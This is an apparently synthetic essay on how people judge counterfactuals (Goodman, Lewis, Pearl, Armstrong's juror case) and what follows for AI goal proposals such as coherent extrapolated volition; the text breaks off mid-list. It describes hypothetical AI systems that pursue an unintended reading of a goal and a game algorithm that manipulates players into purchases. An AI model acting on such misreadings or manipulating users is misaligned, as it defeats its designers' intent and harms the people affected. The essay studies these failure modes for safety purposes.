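# Would an advanced AI reason about counterfactuals as people do, and what happens if a safety scheme assumes so?

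## Counterfactuals and the habits people use to judge them

A counterfactual is a claim about what would be true if the facts were different, such as "if the bridge had been open, the ambulance would have arrived in time". The "if" part is called the antecedent, and the rest is the consequent. People rely on counterfactuals when they assign blame or learn from a mistake, and philosophers have used them to analyse causation, knowledge and free choice.

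Some proposals for making advanced AI safe also use counterfactuals to define what the system should do. One kind directs the AI to do what a certain person would decide after long reflection, although the person never goes through that reflection. Another scores an AI's answer by what would have happened if nobody had read it. These short definitions leave most of the hypothetical world undescribed. The designers have a rough idea of how they would fill in the rest, and the proposals work as intended only if the AI fills it in roughly the same way.

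### What the words leave open

Even a simple counterfactual depends on many unstated conditions. The philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated this in 1947 with "if I had struck this match, it would have lit". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) lists some of the conditions that must hold for the sentence to be true: oxygen, a dry match, little wind, enough friction and the laws of physics. A person judging the sentence cannot imagine the match being struck and keep every other actual fact, because one of those facts is that the match did not light. Goodman wanted to keep only the facts that would still hold if someone had struck the match. But "would still hold if" is itself a counterfactual, so the explanation is circular.

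W. V. Quine, another American philosopher, gave a harder case in 1960 with two sentences about the Korean War: if Caesar were in command, he would use the atom bomb, and if Caesar were in command, he would use catapults. Someone who asserts the first gives Caesar a modern arsenal and keeps his ruthlessness, while someone who asserts the second keeps his first-century BC knowledge of weapons. No further research into Caesar or Korea would decide between them. Lewis (1979), in *Counterfactual Dependence and Time's Arrow*, held that it is right to say either, though not both together, since each is true in some contexts. Quine himself, in a passage quoted in Rieger (2017), *Was Quine right about subjunctive conditionals?*, wrote that a listener can only guess which features of the real world to preserve, based on the speaker's likely purpose in telling the story.

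Some counterfactuals are less loose than this. Quine was fairly comfortable with "this glass would break if someone struck it", because he took fragility to be a physical state of the glass, which science can describe without any "if". Counterfactuals are loosest when no established mechanism supports them and the antecedent would require large changes to the world. A claim about what a person would think after reflecting for a thousand years seems closer to the claim about Caesar in Korea than to the one about the glass.

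### Lewis's ranking of possible worlds

The most popular account among philosophers is one that David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker developed at about the same time, around 1970. It uses possible worlds, meaning complete ways that things might have been. Roughly, a counterfactual is true if its consequent holds in the closest worlds where its antecedent holds, the closest worlds being those that otherwise differ least from ours. Lewis put it more exactly. "If it were that A, then it would be that C" is true if some world where A and C both hold is more similar to the actual world, overall, than any world where A holds and C does not. (If no possible world makes A true, as when someone supposes that a fixed calculation had come out differently, the standard version counts the claim as trivially true.)

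This approach depends on what "similar" means, and the everyday meaning gives wrong answers. Kit Fine showed this in 1975 with a story about President Nixon and the button that launches America's nuclear missiles. Suppose Nixon never presses it, no nuclear war ever happens, and the launch system is in perfect order. Then it seems plainly true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear war. But a world where he presses it and the signal happens to fail in the wire looks far more like ours than a world destroyed by nuclear war does, so the sentence is false by the everyday standard of similarity.

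Lewis replied by comparing four worlds in which Nixon presses the button. He assumed for the sake of argument that the laws of nature are deterministic, so a different present requires either a different past or a small breach of those laws, which he called a miracle.

The first world matches ours until shortly before Nixon presses the button, when a small miracle makes a few extra neurons fire in his brain. He presses it, and war follows by the ordinary laws. The second world contains no miracle, so for Nixon to press the button, its history must differ from ours however far back one looks. The third begins like the first, but a second small miracle stops the signal. There is no war, though the button carries fingerprints, the wire is slightly warm and Nixon is trembling. In the fourth world, an enormous miracle stops the signal and wipes out every trace of the button press, including the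 memories and the light that has already left through the window, so that the world matches ours perfectly from then on.

People who accept the sentence about the war are treating the first world as the closest. Lewis asked what ranking of departures from fact would put it there, and arrived at these priorities, in descending order of importance:

1. Avoid large and varied breaches of the laws of nature, spread over many places.
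2. Make the region of space and time in which the two worlds match perfectly as large as possible.
3. Avoid even small, local breaches of law.
4. Give little or no weight to approximate likeness in particular facts, however much those facts matter to people.

The fourth world loses on the first priority. The second world loses on the second priority because it has no stretch of perfect match. The third world loses on the third priority because it requires an extra small miracle, which produces only an approximate likeness.

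Lewis openly started from the counterfactuals that people accept and looked for a measure of similarity that would reproduce them, rather than deriving the measure's priorities from physics or logic. An instruction to an AI to "consider the closest world" therefore doesn't specify which world people would judge closest unless someone also supplies the measure, which itself comes from human judgment.

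Lewis's priorities do not cover every context. He borrowed an example in which Jim and Jack quarrelled yesterday and Jack is still furious. If Jim asked Jack for help today, Jack would refuse. But Jim is too proud to ask for help after a quarrel, so if he did ask, there would have to have been no quarrel, and Jack, who is usually generous, would help. Lewis called the second line of reasoning back-tracking because it runs from a changed present to a changed past. He thought it legitimate when the conversation calls for it. His priorities describe the default, in which the past stays as it was, and people return to that default as soon as the conversation no longer calls for back-tracking.

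Rieger gives some reason to doubt that a non-human reasoner would arrive at the same default of keeping the past fixed. He argues against the idea that counterfactuals describe a reality independent of minds. In his view, what people hold fixed is at best a matter of agreement among them, "saturated in the particular local interests of humans". If he is right, learning more about the world will not be enough to make a system judge counterfactuals as people do. But the default also has a practical merit. Lewis credits the philosopher Jonathan Bennett with the point that, with unlimited back-tracking, people would know far too little to work out which counterfactuals are true. Keeping the past fixed makes the task manageable, which may recommend the default to anything that has to plan with limited knowledge. It does not settle the Caesar example, though, because the dispute there is about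 what to carry over from one century to another.

### Pearl's three steps

Computer scientists and statisticians mostly use a different account, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl put into its standard form. It starts from a causal model, which consists of a set of variables, a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and an equation for each variable that gives its value in terms of its direct causes. The model represents unobserved causes as background variables.

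Suppose that a school offers a revision class before a quiz. Let X be 1 for a pupil who attends and 0 for a pupil who does not. Let U stand for how well prepared the pupil is anyway, which nobody observes, and let Y be the mark. The equation is

Y = X + U,

so that the class adds one mark to whatever the pupil would have scored. A pupil attends and scores 3. What would the pupil have scored without the class? Pearl's procedure takes three steps.

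1. **Abduction.** Infer the unobserved background from what actually happened. Here X = 1 and Y = 3, so 3 = 1 + U, and U = 2.
2. **Intervention.** Set X to 0 by hand, and delete whatever normally determines X. Pearl writes this as do(X = 0).
3. **Prediction.** Work forward through the remaining equations with the U from the first step: Y = 0 + 2 = 2.

The pupil would have scored 2. The first step makes this an answer about the particular pupil, because it carries what the actual result revealed into the hypothetical case. The second step plays much the same role as Lewis's small miracle. It changes the one thing the antecedent mentions without changing that thing's causes.

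Conditioning on the antecedent, by contrast, means treating it as news and updating every belief in light of it, including beliefs about what led up to it. In the school example, suppose also that preparation, U, takes the values 0, 1, 2 and 3 equally often, and that a pupil attends the class exactly when U is 2 or more, because only the keen ones bother. Learning that a pupil stayed away is then evidence of poor preparation. U must be 0 or 1, and because the class added nothing to the mark, the mark is also 0 or 1. The question "what if the pupil had not attended?" can therefore be read in three ways, each with a different answer.

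| What someone asks | What the answer assumes about U | Mark without the class |
|---|---|---|
| What would this pupil, who attended and scored 3, have scored? | U stays at 2 | 2 |
| What would a pupil picked at random score if the school barred the pupil from the class? | U is 0, 1, 2 or 3, equally often | 1.5 on average |
| What does a pupil score who, as one learns, stayed away? | U is 0 or 1 | 0.5 on average |

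English faintly marks the difference between news and supposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with a well-known pair of sentences about President Kennedy's assassination. "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did" is true, because Kennedy is dead and somebody killed him. "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have" is, as far as anyone knows, false. People judge the first sentence by treating Oswald's innocence as news and fitting it to everything else they know, and the second by imagining how events would have gone without his act. Back-tracking about Jim and Jack resembles the first method, because it treats Jim's request as a clue to what happened yesterday.

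Conditioning on something already known to be false also requires deciding what to forget, because "the pupil stayed away" contradicts any stock of beliefs that includes "the pupil attended". The philosopher Ernest Adams proposed using the beliefs a person held before learning that the antecedent was false, which makes conditioning a serious candidate for the meaning of some counterfactuals. But one must still decide how far back to go. In the school example, somebody who forgets only the attendance and still remembers the mark of 3 is left with a contradiction, since no pupil who stays away can score more than 1.

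In one well-known case, Pearl's procedure follows people's judgments more easily than Lewis's priorities do. Someone offers you a bet on heads, you decline, and the coin lands heads. Most people agree that if you had bet, you would have won, so they hold the result of the toss fixed even though it came after your refusal. Lewis's fourth priority gives little or no weight to matching a particular fact like this one. Lewis knew of the case and admitted that he could not explain why such facts sometimes count. A causal model easily gives the same answer as people do because it has no arrow from the bet to the coin, so changing the bet doesn't change how the coin lands.

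The calculation takes no effort because somebody has already drawn the graph. The user has to supply the model for Pearl's three steps, much as the user of Lewis's account has to supply the measure of similarity. Suppose the right equation for the quiz is Y = X × U, so that preparation earns marks only for pupils who attend the class. This equation fits the observed pupil equally well, with U = 3, but the three steps now give a mark of 0 without the class, whereas the first equation gave 2. More data may rule out one of the equations, but different graphs can fit the same statistics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also records a continuing dispute over whether anyone can say what the equations mean without using counterfactuals, and if nobody can, the account runs into Goodman's circle again. With Caesar, the user has to decide whether "in command in Korea" changes the weapons he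 knows about or only his rank, and the three steps don't help with that decision.

### Counterfactual heuristics

People judge counterfactuals without writing down a similarity measure or a graph. They use counterfactual heuristics, which are mostly unstated habits for deciding what else changes, and what stays fixed, when they suppose something false. A woman who misses her train says, "If I had left ten minutes earlier, I would have caught it." She changes the time she left and keeps the timetable, the traffic and the train's punctual departure fixed. She and her listeners also leave the causes of her lateness alone and only consider what would have happened after she left. If she left late because her mother telephoned, they would not normally object that an earlier start would have meant no call, that a mother who did not call might have been ill, and that the woman would then not have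 been going to the station at all.

Experiments on simple physical scenes fit this account. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes a model of how people judge whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate. In the model, a person imagines the scene without A, keeps everything else the same, and simulates where B would have gone. The simulation is noisy, so its result can vary from run to run. If B misses the gate in three runs out of four, the model assigns 75% confidence to A being the cause. In one test, some participants watched 18 animations and judged whether A had caused B to go through, while others judged whether B would have missed without A. The two sets of answers matched closely, with a correlation of 0.96. Eye-tracking results also fit the model. When participants had to judge causes, about a quarter of their rapid eye movements before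 the collision landed near the path B would have taken on its own, compared with 8% when they only had to judge where B went.

This is good evidence that people run such simulations, but weaker evidence about what they hold fixed in harder cases. Billiard balls have no motives or relationships, so someone imagining the table without ball A has little reason to change anything else about the setup. People are also selective about which alternatives they think of, which a separate literature studies.

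### Three senses in which an AI might share them

An advanced AI could share these heuristics in three senses. It *predicts* them if it can forecast what people will say about a counterfactual. It *uses* them if it applies them when it works out what would have happened. It is *bound by* them if its goal is evaluated using them, so that what counts as success depends on how people interpret the hypothetical.

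The school example shows that an AI can predict how people would judge a counterfactual without using that judgment itself. Suppose the school pays the teacher of the revision class a bonus for every mark the class adds, and an AI runs the scheme. The rule defines the added marks as the pupil's actual mark minus the mark the pupil would have had without the class. The program that applies the rule estimates the second number as the average mark of pupils who stayed away, which is 0.5, so for the pupil who scored 3 it pays for 2.5 marks. If asked what the parents would say, the same AI may correctly answer that they would put the pupil's mark without the class at 2 and the gain at 1. But it keeps paying for 2.5 marks, because it does not reason that way in its own estimates and its goal does not refer to the parents' judgment.

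An AI's goal can also bind it to the human reading of a counterfactual when its own reasoning doesn't use that reading. If the school rewrites the rule to pay for the gain "as the parents would judge it", the human reading binds the AI even if its own estimates still rest on pupils who stayed away, because its prediction of the parents' judgment now feeds into the goal. Conversely, the AI might reason about its own plans as a person would while a formula in its goal still conditions. A test showing that a system gives human-like answers to counterfactual questions is therefore direct evidence only that it can predict human judgments. Whether it is evidence of anything more depends on how the system produces the answers and how its designers wrote the goal.

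A failure in the second sense causes problems too. In the Stanford HAI interview *Humans Use Counterfactuals to Reason About Causality. Can AI?* (2024), Gerstenberg points out that people take "A caused B" to mean that B would not have happened without A. An AI that did not share that mental model would give explanations that made no sense to its users. This is a nuisance and possibly dangerous, but users at least have a chance to notice it.

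When an AI's goal refers to a hypothetical world, its designers may have no chance to correct a misreading. In conversation, a misreading does little harm. If one person imagines Caesar with bombers and another imagines him with catapults, the next remark usually clears it up, and Lewis observed that cooperative listeners shift towards whatever reading gives the speaker a chance of being right. A system that pursues a goal has to fill in whatever the definition left out before it can act, and it then acts on its own interpretation. Greater capability makes it better at working out what follows from that interpretation and at bringing it about, without necessarily bringing the interpretation closer to what the designers had in mind. Experience may not reveal the error either. In the Stanford HAI interview, Gerstenberg remarks that people can disagree forever about whether things would have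 gone better without a war, because nobody will ever see the world in which it was not fought.

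## A juror told to ignore a conviction: four readings of one instruction

Judges ask jurors to reason about an unreal world whenever they tell them to ignore something they have just heard. *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a LessWrong post by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, works through one such instruction. A man called RM is on trial for killing Tybalt C. (the names come from *Romeo and Juliet*). A journalist giving evidence blurts out that RM took part in a street brawl with the Capulet gang. The judge interrupts to say that RM's conviction for the brawl is spent, meaning too old to count against him, and that the jury must disregard what the statement implies and "act as if RM was not involved in the street brawl".

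The jurors roughly know what the judge wants. But the interruption is strong evidence that the brawl happened, because a judge would be unlikely to call a conviction spent if there had never been one. A juror who supposes that RM was not in the brawl must therefore account for having heard the judge's words. Armstrong describes four ways to do this, which he calls the causal, evidential, closest-world and closest-model readings.

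### What the judge's words do to the verdict

Armstrong draws the case as a causal graph. Taking part in the brawl makes bad character almost certain, and bad character makes guilt almost certain. The brawl also goes together with the exchange in court, here called the remark for short. He makes each of these links 99.9% reliable, but he gives no figure for the possibility that causes the trouble, which is a conspiracy to frame RM. Suppose, with softer numbers than his, that:

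- a juror puts the chance of guilt at 0.8 if the brawl happened, 0.5 if it did not, and 0.05 if there is a conspiracy, since few people bother to frame a guilty man;
- a conspiracy has a prior probability of 0.0001 and would certainly produce the remark;
- with neither a brawl nor a conspiracy, the remark has a chance of 0.00001, because the journalist and the judge would both have to be wrong.

On the evidential reading, the juror conditions on there having been no brawl. The juror did hear the remark, so that stays as a fact, and something has to explain it:

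P(conspiracy | remark, no brawl) = 0.0001 / (0.0001 + 0.9999 × 0.00001) ≈ 0.91

The chance of guilt is then 0.91 × 0.05 + 0.09 × 0.5, or about 0.09. The judge wanted to move the jury from 0.8 to 0.5, but this juror now thinks RM is very probably innocent because somebody mentioned his criminal record. Armstrong points out that the judge clearly did not mean the instruction this way.

On the causal reading, the juror uses Pearl's "do" to set the brawl to false and cut it off from its causes. The brawl has no causes in this graph, so there is nothing to cut, and the answer is again 0.09.

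The closest-world reading lets the remark go as well. The juror imagines a trial in which RM was not in the brawl and nobody said that he was. The juror knows this world is not the real one, but it is a perfectly ordinary world. The conspiracy falls back to 0.0001 and guilt comes out at 0.49996. (The closest-model reading is for jurors who know too much for this to work, and comes up below.)

The figure of 0.09 depends heavily on how few ordinary explanations there are for the remark. For example, a court might have convicted RM of the brawl by mistake. In that case, the journalist reported honestly, the judge was right to call the conviction spent, and RM was not at the brawl. If explanations like this raise the chance of the remark without brawl or conspiracy from 0.00001 to 0.001, the probability of the conspiracy is only 0.09 and the probability of guilt rises to 0.46, close to what the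 judge wanted. As Armstrong writes, "unlikely explanations will have unlikely consequences", so conditioning goes badly wrong when every remaining explanation of the evidence is strange.

### The tattoo

Armstrong separates the causal reading from the evidential one by giving the brawl a cause. Suppose the jury has seen that RM has the Montague gang's tattoo, and knows that every member of the gang took part in the brawl. Gang membership leads to both the tattoo and the brawl.

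The evidential juror keeps every arrow, so if RM was not in the brawl, he is not a Montague, and the tattoo needs another explanation. Armstrong suggests a mad tattooist who marks people in their sleep. In a town where that happens, RM may well be innocent for some equally odd reason. The causal juror cuts the arrow from the gang to the brawl and so does not need the tattooist. This juror believes that RM is a Montague, that every Montague was in the brawl, and that RM was not. Armstrong calls these beliefs inelegant, but they distort the juror's reasoning less. The remark is still evidence of a conspiracy, because it is an effect of the brawl and the causal juror holds it fixed.

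Armstrong then reverses one arrow in the graph by supposing that the brawl was an initiation ceremony, so that taking part in it made RM a Montague. The brawl now has no cause in the graph, so the causal juror has no arrow to cut and must again explain the tattoo by imagining a mad tattooist. The closest-world juror imagines that RM has no tattoo, isn't in the gang, and made no remark in court.

### Pearl's full procedure

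Armstrong's causal reading is not what Pearl's three steps would give. Armstrong calculates

P(guilt | remark, do(no brawl)),

which treats the remark as something the jury heard in a world without the brawl. Pearl's procedure asks how likely it is that RM would be guilty had there been no brawl, given a remark that the jury heard in the actual world, where there presumably was one. It uses the remark to learn about the background, removes the brawl, and then works out afresh everything that depends on the brawl, including the remark.

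Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, makes the same distinction between the two sentences about Oswald, arguing that people hold Kennedy's death fixed when they judge "someone else did" and leave it open when they judge "someone else would have". A juror who denies the brawl but holds the remark fixed is reasoning as people do about "someone else did", with the conspirators as the "someone else".

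Suppose the jury gave the brawl a probability of 0.1 before hearing the remark, and that a brawl would certainly have led to the remark. Hearing it then raises the probability of the conspiracy from 0.0001 to only about 0.001, because the brawl is enough to explain the remark. Without the brawl, there would almost certainly have been no remark, so the probability of guilt is 0.999 × 0.5 + 0.001 × 0.05, or very nearly 0.5.

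| How the juror reasons | The remark | Chance of a conspiracy | Chance of guilt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the judge and believes in the brawl | kept | 0.0001 | 0.8 |
| Armstrong's causal or evidential reading | kept | 0.91 | 0.09 |
| Armstrong's closest world | dropped | 0.0001 | 0.5 |
| Pearl's three steps | worked out afresh | 0.001 | 0.5 |

So the vast conspiracy is a problem for conditioning and for a shortened version of Pearl's method, but not for the full method. The full method also avoids the mad tattooist. If RM's gang membership led to the brawl, he is still a Montague, which explains his tattoo. If the brawl led to his membership, he has neither the membership nor the tattoo.

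The answer still depends on which way the causal arrows point. Suppose that a Montague who missed the brawl is guilty with probability 0.7, since belonging to a gang counts against him anyway. If membership led to the brawl, Pearl's juror keeps the membership and arrives at 0.7. If the brawl was the initiation, the juror drops the membership too and arrives at 0.5. Armstrong thinks such choices are partly arbitrary, because most laws of physics are time-reversible and one can often draw an arrow either way. That seems too strong here, because an investigator could find out whether RM joined the gang before the brawl or by taking part in it. The difficulty is that the judge's order doesn't seem to depend on this fact, since a rule about spent convictions presumably protects an old gang member as much as a new recruit.

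Armstrong does not discuss a worse case, in which the jury has never seen a tattoo, only Montagues were in the brawl, and gang membership came before the brawl. The remark is now the jury's only evidence that RM belongs to the gang. Pearl's first step infers his membership from the remark, and the second step leaves it unchanged because it is a cause of the brawl, not an effect. The answer is about 0.7. The judge told the jury to disregard what the remark implies, yet the verdict still depends on one of its implications. The reason for using Pearl's procedure with the revision class was that it carries over what actual events reveal, but in the courtroom the judge has forbidden this.

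*Backtracking Counterfactuals* (von Kügelgen, Mohamed and Beckers, 2022) describes a method that avoids this. It keeps the causal laws intact and changes the background conditions, instead of using Pearl's interventions, which the paper compares to small miracles. If every Montague was in the brawl and RM was not, then RM was never a Montague, so he has no tattoo and nobody makes the remark. Guilt is 0.5 whichever way the arrow points. This agrees with Armstrong's closest world but not with Lewis's usual ranking, which would keep RM's past in the gang and have him miss the brawl through some small accident.

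But backtracking also discards the tattoo, which the jury properly saw and the judge never excluded. If RM's gang membership is a legitimate part of the prosecution's case, backtracking gives him a benefit that the rule on spent convictions does not. No single method gives the right answer for both the jury that saw the tattoo and the jury that did not, unless someone also specifies which evidence the supposition may change.

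### The same trouble in a learning system

A machine can face the same problem outside a courtroom. In *Counterfactual control incentives*, the earlier post that led to the juror example, Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman describe a mobile game that makes money when players buy weapons. The game's algorithm picks each beginner's first opponent. A beginner who loses to an expert with a flashy, expensive mace comes to overrate the mace and buys one, although a cheaper longsword is just as good. To discourage this manipulation, the designers have the algorithm choose opponents based on what the player would buy if the match had not changed how the player ranks the weapons, everything else being equal.

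"Everything else" includes what the player learns about fighting. Someone who watches an expert use a mace starts to learn how to use one. The algorithm must therefore predict what a player would buy if they had picked up the skill but had not come to overrate the weapon, and in its data those two changes always occur together. The designers' fix works if the algorithm attributes purchases to the ranking. But attributing them to the skill fits the data equally well, and an algorithm that does so keeps pushing maces as if there were no fix.

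With more data, the algorithm might find a few players who learned about the mace without overrating it. Those players could be unusual, such as an artist who buys the mace because it looks good, and the algorithm would then base its treatment of every player on that artist. One commenter on the post proposed also holding the player's skill at its original value. This helps, but each additional variable the designers hold fixed makes the algorithm less able to raise sales.

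### Reasoners who know too much

The closest-world reading is easy to apply when the juror has only a remark and a tattoo to set aside. Armstrong next imagines a juror who has been RM's friend since youth, watched him plan the brawl for days, saw it happen and has videos of it. This juror has to deny a large part of their own life to suppose that RM wasn't there.

Armstrong makes the same point about experts. Most people can easily assume that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. A palaeontologist knows that it was about 66 million, and the assumption conflicts with what they have learned from a career of studying fossils. Likewise, a climatologist finds it harder than other people do to suppose that the globe isn't warming.

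If the reasoner holds the evidence fixed, more evidence of the brawl makes it favour a conspiracy more strongly. Suppose the juror has a second, independent sign of the brawl that would also have a chance of 0.00001 if there were neither a brawl nor a conspiracy. The chance of both signs occurring by coincidence is one in ten billion, while a conspiracy that arranged both still has a prior of one in ten thousand. The odds in favour of the conspiracy rise from 10:1 to 1,000,000:1.

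*JFK was not assassinated* (Armstrong, 2016) describes an agent that gives the assassination a probability of zero, whatever the evidence. At first the agent decides that the films are fakes and the body is a double's. After years of finding no flaw in the conspiracy, it learns to expect that new evidence will point to an assassination, because it believes the conspirators have been so thorough. Eventually it considers a perfect conspiracy less likely than a single miracle, in which Oswald missed and the president's head exploded at the same moment from natural causes. By then its forecasts are almost the same as everybody else's. Armstrong adds in a comment that the error is largest after a moderate amount of investigation.

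A forced supposition can cause problems for a system that knows more than any person. If the system knows a moderate amount about the matter, the supposition can lead it to infer plots everywhere. If it knows nearly everything, the supposition may stop having any effect. A juror who knew that much would think that RM missed the brawl by some untraceable fluke and that everything else about him, including his temper and his friends, is just as if he had been there. The juror's estimate of guilt would go back towards 0.8.

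Pearl's method and the closest-world reading both let the evidence change, which removes the plots but leaves more to decide. A palaeontologist asked to suppose the later date must decide whether the dinosaurs lived on for another 11 million years, and what the mammals did in the meantime, or whether the rocks are younger than the dating methods indicate. Most other people never notice this choice. A very knowledgeable AI might notice choices that no human has considered, and for those it would have no human habit to copy. It could still predict what people would say if someone explained the choice to them, but that helps only if its goal refers to their answer.

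Armstrong's fourth reading, the closest model, tries to avoid the problem by removing the expertise. The friend of RM asks how a generic juror would treat a generic defendant, using a model of the world as close as possible to the friend's own but without the special knowledge. The closest-world reading works again in that simpler model.

Removing knowledge cleanly by instruction is hard. Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Can Prompts Rewind Time for LLMs?*, told three language models to answer as if they knew nothing after a certain date. The models succeeded about 82.5% of the time when asked directly for a fact that had changed, about 70% when asked about a word whose meaning had shifted, and about 19.2% when the later event only had a causal influence on the answer. For example, a model that should not know about the pandemic might be asked whether an event planned for the summer of 2020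 would go ahead. The models could usually leave out the forbidden fact but not its consequences, and jurors have the same difficulty. These results are for models from 2025 using prompts alone, and a follow-up, *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026), proposes recall-based prompting strategies to improve on them. The results also concern particular events, and nobody has a list of what a "non-expert" version of a system with superhuman knowledge ought to forget.

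### The purpose of the supposition

Armstrong concludes that specifying a counterfactual takes more than requiring a variable to have some value. The purpose of a supposition can matter more than its content. For example, a famous television commentator might say that the dinosaurs died out 55 million years ago. If we assume that date in order to imagine that the commentator is reliable, the fossils don't matter at all. If we assume it in order to imagine that palaeontologists are hiding the true date, an expert should set aside what they know about their colleagues and look at the matter as an outsider would. In a trial, the purpose is to be reasonably fair to the accused, and the juror can use that to decide what to ignore.

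Human jurors, too, seem to be sensitive to an instruction's purpose. *Can Jurors Disregard Inadmissible Evidence?* (Sandberg, Neal and O'Hara 2024) reviews earlier experiments in which a judge excluded a wiretap recording. Mock jurors voted guilty more often when the judge said the police had obtained it illegally than when the judge said it was unreliable. Only unreliability bears on whether the recording is accurate. The rule about spent convictions is more like the exclusion for illegality, since RM really was in the brawl.

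Sandberg and colleagues gave 624 people a written murder trial that closely resembles Armstrong's, with an old conviction that the law excludes. Neither hearing about the conviction nor being told to disregard it made a significant difference to the verdicts, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction would have worked against evidence that people found persuasive. The earlier research they review mostly finds that such instructions fail. This matters for any plan to have an AI handle suppositions "as people do". A system that predicted jurors perfectly would often predict that they let the conviction count. But the judge wants jurors to disregard it, so an AI's goal would have to specify what jurors are supposed to do.

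The first commenter on Armstrong's post replies that most of the difficulty is in his last step, where a program has to find the common-sense model that the speaker has in mind. Another commenter suggests treating counterfactuals as tools that people construct, and asking what they are for. Across a range of possible worlds, agents do better with some kinds of counterfactual than with others. But somebody has to say which worlds are possible before making the comparison, so the commenter admits that the suggestion is somewhat circular, though not fatally. The suggestion also covers only what is useful to the agent itself. The rule on spent convictions exists for the sake of the accused, and a juror who only wanted to reach the correct verdict would have a good reason to break it.

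Another commenter suggests, more practically, that the AI could set up a sub-reasoner and give it only a "white list" of permitted observations, which would include everything the judge allowed but not the remark. A computer system can do this, but people can't, because what they have heard affects how they perceive the rest of the trial. A later comment approves of this approach.

Experiments on language models give it some support. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) reports a test of eight models that grade other systems' answers, using about 185,000 valid responses. Seven of the eight shifted their grades when they saw a score from an earlier evaluation, although the experimenters had chosen that score at random. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) cites the finding that telling models to disregard the scores does not remove the effect. However, in a smaller test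 of 441 samples, a warning reduced the estimated effect on accuracy to zero, give or take about five percentage points. Where the work allows it, the direct safeguard is to leave the scores out.

The sub-reasoner does well if the case includes no tattoo. It hasn't been given the journalist's remark, so it keeps the probability that RM was in the brawl at 0.1 and calculates the probability of guilt as 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.53. But it fails when the tattoo is included, because the tattoo is permitted evidence and everyone in Verona knows that every Montague was in the brawl. The sub-reasoner infers that RM is a Montague and so was in the brawl, which raises the probability of guilt to 0.8 even without the remark. To prevent this, somebody would also have to remove the tattoo or the common knowledge from the list, and deciding which to remove again requires knowing what the judge's rule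 is for.

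## Goals defined by what a hypothetical person would decide

Several proposals for the goal of a very capable AI depend on what people would want if they had reflected for years under better conditions than anyone has ever had. The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity. The designers describe a process that would work out what is good, rather than stating it themselves, and direct the AI to pursue whatever the process would conclude.

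*Indirect decision theory*, an essay by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, gives a short version. The value of a possible world w is

U(w) = how good I would judge w to be, after an idealised process of reflection,

and the AI should take the action a that makes the expected value of U(w), given do(a), as large as possible. The notation contains one counterfactual, do(a), which compares the actions open to the AI, and Christiano suggests leaving the AI to work out what that one means. The words "I would judge" contain another. Four proposals handle that "would" in different ways.

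### Coherent extrapolated volition

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, when the diamond is in box B. In one sense Fred wants box B, because he would have asked for it if he had known where the diamond was. Yudkowsky calls this Fred's volition. Supposing that Fred knew changes only one of his beliefs, and it doesn't matter how he came to hold the new one, since he would choose box B whether he had peeked or a friend had told him.

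Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of AI, and asks what code he would want a powerful AI to have. To decide, Fred would need years of education, answers to moral questions he doesn't yet know how to ask, and perhaps more intelligence. This time it matters a great deal how he learned, and Yudkowsky accepts that Fred would write different AIs in different possible futures. On Lewis's account, if the code Fred writes varies among the closest worlds in which he gets his education, then no sentence of the form "Fred would write this code" is true.

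The full proposal applies the same idea to everyone. The AI should do what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up further together. It should act only where people's wishes agree, which is what "coherent" means in the title. So the AI has to imagine billions of people changing and influencing one another. Yudkowsky rejects the simpler method of imagining each person reflecting alone in a padded cell, because it would leave out the social forces that make people kinder.

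A procedure that Yudkowsky calls the "dynamic" has to fill the gaps. It takes a reading of Fred's brain and whatever else the AI knows, does "something complicated", and returns Fred's volition. He points out that the name does not make the procedure work, since a program could imagine Fred replaced by a potted plant and read his wishes from the waving leaves. He thinks nobody could write the right procedure as an ordinary program, and expects the designers to teach it to a generally intelligent AI. The proposal therefore relies heavily on how the AI learns to interpret "would".

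The definition gives some guidance on what to hold fixed. In one example, Fred has decided to kill Steve and says it is because Steve hurts people, but in fact Fred hates Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. That hope would grow stronger over the years. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's volition does not include the killing. The words "the people we wished we were" refer to the person Fred hopes to become, so they rule out an extrapolation in which he keeps his hatred and his hope fades, though this sometimes happens to people.

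Yudkowsky also proposes three rough measures of how far to trust a result:

- Spread is high when the AI cannot predict what the person would want.
- Muddle is high when the person's wishes contradict one another.
- Distance is high when the result would be hard to explain to the person as they are now.

Yudkowsky says that if spread and muddle are too high, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down, rather than guess. He would also let the extrapolated people forbid things more easily than demand them. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves would attach huge value to cheesecake, for reasons nobody alive can follow. He thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes that exist.

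These precautions protect against uncertainty better than against misreading. The AI calculates spread using its own dynamic, so if the dynamic uses an unintended reading of the supposition but produces the same answer every time, the spread is zero. Distance gives a better check, at least for modest extrapolations, because someone can explain the result to the real Fred and see whether he agrees.

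The definition also requires the AI to extrapolate our wishes "as we wish that extrapolated". This binds the AI to a human reading of the hypothetical, in the third sense illustrated by the revision class. But Fred has never considered how to extrapolate his wishes. To find out what he would say, the AI has to extrapolate him using whatever reading it already has, which is much the same circle that Goodman ran into with the match.

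### A person defined by a formula

In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) tried to replace the loose words with mathematics. He thought the result was the first precisely specified goal that would not obviously lead to terrible consequences if an AI pursued it without restrictions, but he did not consider it an adequate solution to the problem of controlling AI. The definition has three parts.

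1. Record in detail how a real person responds to what they see and hear. Define the person mathematically as the simplest model that fits the record.
2. Put that model in a hypothetical environment with enormous computing power. According to the summary in *Superintelligence 21*, a reading guide to Bostrom's book, the virtual person can also make copies of himself, and so has company and assistance.
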